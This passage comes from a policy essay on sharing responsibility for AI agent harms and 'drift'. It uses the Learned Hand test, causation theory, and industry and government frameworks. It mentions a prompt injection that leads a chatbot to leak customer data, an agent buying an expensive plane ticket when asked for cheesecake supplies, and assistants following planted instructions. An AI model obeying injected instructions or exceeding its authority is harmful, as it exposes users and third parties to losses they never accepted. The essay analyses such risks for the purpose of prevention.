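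Strict limits may also push people towards less safe options. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, warns that companies that refuse employees' requests for agents get "shadow adoption, which has zero telemetry and generally no off switch". Developers face a similar problem if strict protections lead users to disable them or choose a product with weaker ones.

Suppose an agent causes 5 incidents a year for every 1,000 users. Strict limits would reduce this to 1, but some users would switch to a rival product that causes 20. If 10% switch, the original 1,000 users will have 2.9 incidents a year, so the limits still help. If 30% switch, they will have 6.7, which is more than the 5 they would have without the limits. The limits stop helping when about 21% of users switch.

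A developer can reduce this risk by choosing limits that rarely interrupt ordinary work, and by allowing an explicit override so people who need one don't have to change products. But the sources that warn about users leaving don't estimate how many would, and a company that profits from loose limits has a reason to assume the number is high. Shavit and colleagues describe a related problem, in which competing companies reduce monitoring to undercut each other on price. A safety standard that applied to every product would help with both problems, because users would have fewer products with loose limits to switch to.

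### The Learned Hand test

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand considered whether a barge owner should have kept someone aboard a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Under his test, omitting the precaution is negligent if *B* < *PL*. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the relevant comparison is between a precaution's burden and the expected harm it prevents.

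Suppose 20,000 people run an assistant and 400 of them expose it to the internet without a password. If the software refused to start in this setting, 300 of the 400 would add a password and the rest would override the refusal. The refusal would cost $60,000 a year, made up of $40,000 for the developer's work and $20,000 for the time that owners lose. A break-in causes an average loss of $5,000. If an exposed assistant has a probability *p* of a break-in each year, the refusal prevents an expected loss of

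300 × $5,000 × *p* = $1,500,000*p*

The developer should add the refusal if this is more than $60,000, which means that *p* must be above 4%.

| Yearly chance of a break-in | Expected loss prevented | Is the precaution due? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $15,000 | No |
| 2% | $30,000 | No |
| 4% | $60,000 | Costs and benefits are equal |
| 10% | $150,000 | Yes |
| 20% | $300,000 | Yes |

The developer thinks the probability is most likely 2%, which would not seem to justify adding the refusal. But the developer also thinks there is a one-in-five chance that attackers have automated the break-in, which would make the probability 20%. Averaging the two possibilities gives 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%. At that probability, the refusal would prevent an expected loss of $84,000, so the developer should add it.

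If the chance of automation is 10% instead of 20%, the average falls to 3.8%. The expected loss prevented is then $57,000, and the precaution is no longer required. It is required only when the chance of automation is above about 11%, and few developers could say with confidence whether it is.

Investigating would help in both cases. The developer might, for example, put decoy assistants online and see how quickly anyone attacks them. If the chance of automation is one in ten, the developer would otherwise do nothing. An investigation then has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a problem that the refusal would solve at a net saving of $240,000, so it is worth up to $24,000. If the chance is one in five, the developer would otherwise add the refusal. An investigation then has a four-in-five chance of avoiding a net loss of $30,000, so it is also worth up to $24,000. Monitoring can therefore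 be worthwhile before a developer knows whether to take a precaution, though these figures assume that the investigation is quick and reliable.

Hand's test counts everyone's costs and losses equally. A company that considered only its own finances would have little reason to spend $40,000 on work to prevent losses that fall almost entirely on other people, and would do nothing unless it feared lawsuits or a bad reputation. The test also requires a dollar value for every loss, which is difficult to set when an agent leaks someone's medical history.

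### When another person's choice comes in between

Competent adults may take risks with their own property. An owner who understands the danger and keeps only holiday photos on a spare computer can reasonably run an assistant without a password. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that when someone makes a free, deliberate and informed decision to cause harm, we usually don't treat a person who acted earlier as its cause.

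Deployers whose agents drift rarely make such a decision. The solicitor freely chose to let routine replies go out unread, but she didn't know the mail filter was off, and she intended no harm. Her choice therefore doesn't show that she accepted the consequences. Even if she had, her clients had not, and neither had the people whose car bookings disappeared at PocketOS.

The appeal to third parties can justify too many restrictions. Car makers know that some drivers will speed and kill other people, yet they sell cars that go much faster than most speed limits. Someone who accepts the fourth premise could conclude that car makers should cap the speed of every car. Others would answer that a cap isn't a small burden, because it would take away a freedom that drivers value. If so, the burden of a precaution includes the freedom that users lose, and reasonable people will weigh that loss differently.

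A developer can reduce the disagreement by treating risks to the owner differently from risks to others. It could let owners override a limit that protects only their own files, while making it harder to remove limits on emailing new recipients or deleting a shared database. This won't always work, because software often can't determine whose data a file contains.

The case that developers have a duty to prevent drift is much stronger for some kinds than for others. Exposing an assistant without a password is a familiar mistake that software can detect on the owner's machine. It takes little effort to prevent and can harm people who never agreed to the risk. People also predictably read approval prompts less carefully over time, but this is much harder to observe, and the developer may have to redesign the product to prevent it.

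### What companies and governments ask for

When several parties could have prevented an agent's mistake, each can blame the others. OpenAI's researchers illustrated this in 2023 with a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model's developer could have made the agent more reliable, and the company deploying it could have required approval for purchases. The user could have declined to let it spend money, and the airline could have required a person to confirm the booking.

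Shavit and colleagues proposed that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. They wanted developers, deployers and users to agree on basic practices so that people could later identify who had not followed them. But they made no firm recommendations on how to allocate accountability, and did not settle when users are responsible for harm caused by using an agent in unintended ways.

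CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry coalition, assigns exactly one accountable party to each component of a system. In its main example, a prompt injection causes a company's chatbot to reveal customers' personal data:

- The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The platform provider is accountable for keeping different customers' systems apart.
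- The application developer is accountable for checking inputs and controlling access to data.
- The organisation deploying the chatbot is accountable for classifying its data and deciding what the chatbot may access.

This makes it easier to find out whose controls failed and who should repair them. It helps less with drift, because drift can happen without any component failing. When the solicitor's colleagues began instructing her assistant, every part of the software may have worked as its supplier promised.

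The Frontier Model Forum also divides responsibility among developers, deployers, tool providers, the services that agents use, and users. It says guidance should match the parts of the system each controls. The Forum accepts much of the first premise, writing in its brief that developers can "anticipate the likely deployment types of their models". But the brief mostly describes what each party can do, not what each must do or what should happen if a party fails to do it. The Forum represents AI companies, which benefit from sharing responsibility with their customers, though that doesn't make the division wrong.

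The companies' own terms place more of the burden on users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes users, including businesses that build products on Anthropic's models, responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply with it, including what those agents do through connected systems. The policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic's consumer terms also make users responsible for all the actions Claude takes for them. ConductAtlas reports a similar change at OpenAI on 30 September 2026. People who use Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, must give clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor what the agents do, and are liable for the agents' transactions.

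Requiring users to monitor an agent works only if they can do it well. In Anthropic's own experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Setting out in a contract who pays for a bad transaction doesn't ensure that users will notice it.

These policies also barely address drift. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of forbidden uses, such as phishing, spam, mass surveillance and installing malware, and nearly all of them are deliberate misuse. The list doesn't cover an assistant that slowly gains thirty users and access to all of a company's files.

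If a model controls physical equipment that could injure people, and no person approves its outputs, Anthropic requires the equipment itself, or a controller independent of the model, to enforce limits such as those on speed, force and temperature. This is close to what follows from the four-premise argument, except that the customer is responsible for meeting the requirement. Anthropic's policy has no comparable rule for an agent that can delete a company's database.

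Anthropic accepts more responsibility elsewhere. *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API* calls safety a shared responsibility and tells businesses that Anthropic's safety features are "not failsafe". It also says Anthropic expects commercial customers to hold the company accountable when those features fail. Anthropic has also changed its products in response to how people use them. For example, it added a mode in which Claude Code presents a plan for approval before starting work, in order to reduce approval fatigue. Customers benefit from such changes, but Anthropic's usage policy doesn't oblige it to keep them.

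Government guidance gives developers more specific tasks. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies made separate recommendations to developers, vendors and operators. They want developers and vendors to build in safe defaults and ways to return an agent to an earlier version. They want vendors and operators to configure agents to stop and ask a person when uncertain, log changes in agents' privileges, and regularly audit them for drift. They also say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

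The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many deployments already go beyond this. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* reports their warning that most organisations give agents far more access than they can safely monitor or control. The guidance is not binding, so developers who ignore it face no direct penalty.

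Singapore began by concentrating on deployers. Under the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026 by IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for what the agents do. If a supplier's product lacks narrow credentials or logs of the agent's actions, IMDA advises the organisation to consider another product, build its own or use the agent for less. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to add these controls, but only if customers notice that they are missing and have an alternative.

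An updated version of the framework covers suppliers in more detail. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), it distinguishes the responsibilities of companies that provide platforms from those of companies that build systems and applications on them. It also recommends tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, which could reveal safety drift. Its recommendation to manage small modifications so that they don't combine into larger problems is aimed at changes like those at the solicitor's firm.

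### Who should do what

A fair division of duties depends on what each party knows and can change. A company that fills several roles has the duties of each.

The model developer should train models to stop or ask when they reach the limits of their authority, and test them with ordinary obstacles, such as missing files, as well as with attacks. It should publish known weaknesses and announce model changes early enough for others to test them. Only the model developer can change how the model is trained, and it can learn from failures in many products. But it usually doesn't know what a particular agent can access, so it can't be the main safeguard against accumulated permissions or forgotten settings.

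Product developers, who combine a model with tools and permissions, should have the largest share of responsibility for preventing drift, because their defaults reach every installation and they know which assumptions the software relies on. They should enforce the important assumptions outside the model, offer narrow permissions that expire, and make the software warn owners when an assumption no longer holds. When they learn that many people use the product in a way they didn't plan for, they should either support that use properly or make it harder to start by accident. Volunteer developers have the same priorities but can't be expected to do as much as a company.

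The deployer should decide which people, data and systems the agent needs, remove access it no longer needs, and review the precautions after each significant change. The deployer is often the only party that knows an employee has left or that a folder now contains medical records. It also benefits from the agent's work and can choose a different supplier. A deployer that overrides a clear and specific protection should take more of the responsibility for what follows, especially if other people bear the risk.

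Users should give instructions only within their own authority, report unexpected behaviour, and leave in place the limits that protect other people. They know what they meant to ask for and are often the first to see that something has gone wrong. Their duties should otherwise be light, because many can't see the agent's settings and nobody can carefully check hundreds of actions a day. Their responsibility also depends on their expertise. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a doctor using a diagnostic agent in a hospital may bear more responsibility for its use than a member of the public using a diagnostic app. In the app's case, more responsibility may fall on the developer.

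Someone who installs an assistant at home is both deployer and user, but usually has no IT department. The product developer should therefore do more for home users than for a large company. For example, it might switch off a home user's unused connections automatically, but only send a reminder to a company's administrator.

At the solicitor's firm, the administrator who switched off the mail filter and forgot about it was acting for the deployer, so the firm had the main duty to record the change and reverse it. The product developer could have made the filter switch itself back on after an hour, or displayed a notice while it was off. The solicitor noticed client mail arriving and could have mentioned it, but nobody had told her the filter was a security measure. The model's developer could have made the assistant more resistant to planted instructions, but it could not have known the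 filter existed.
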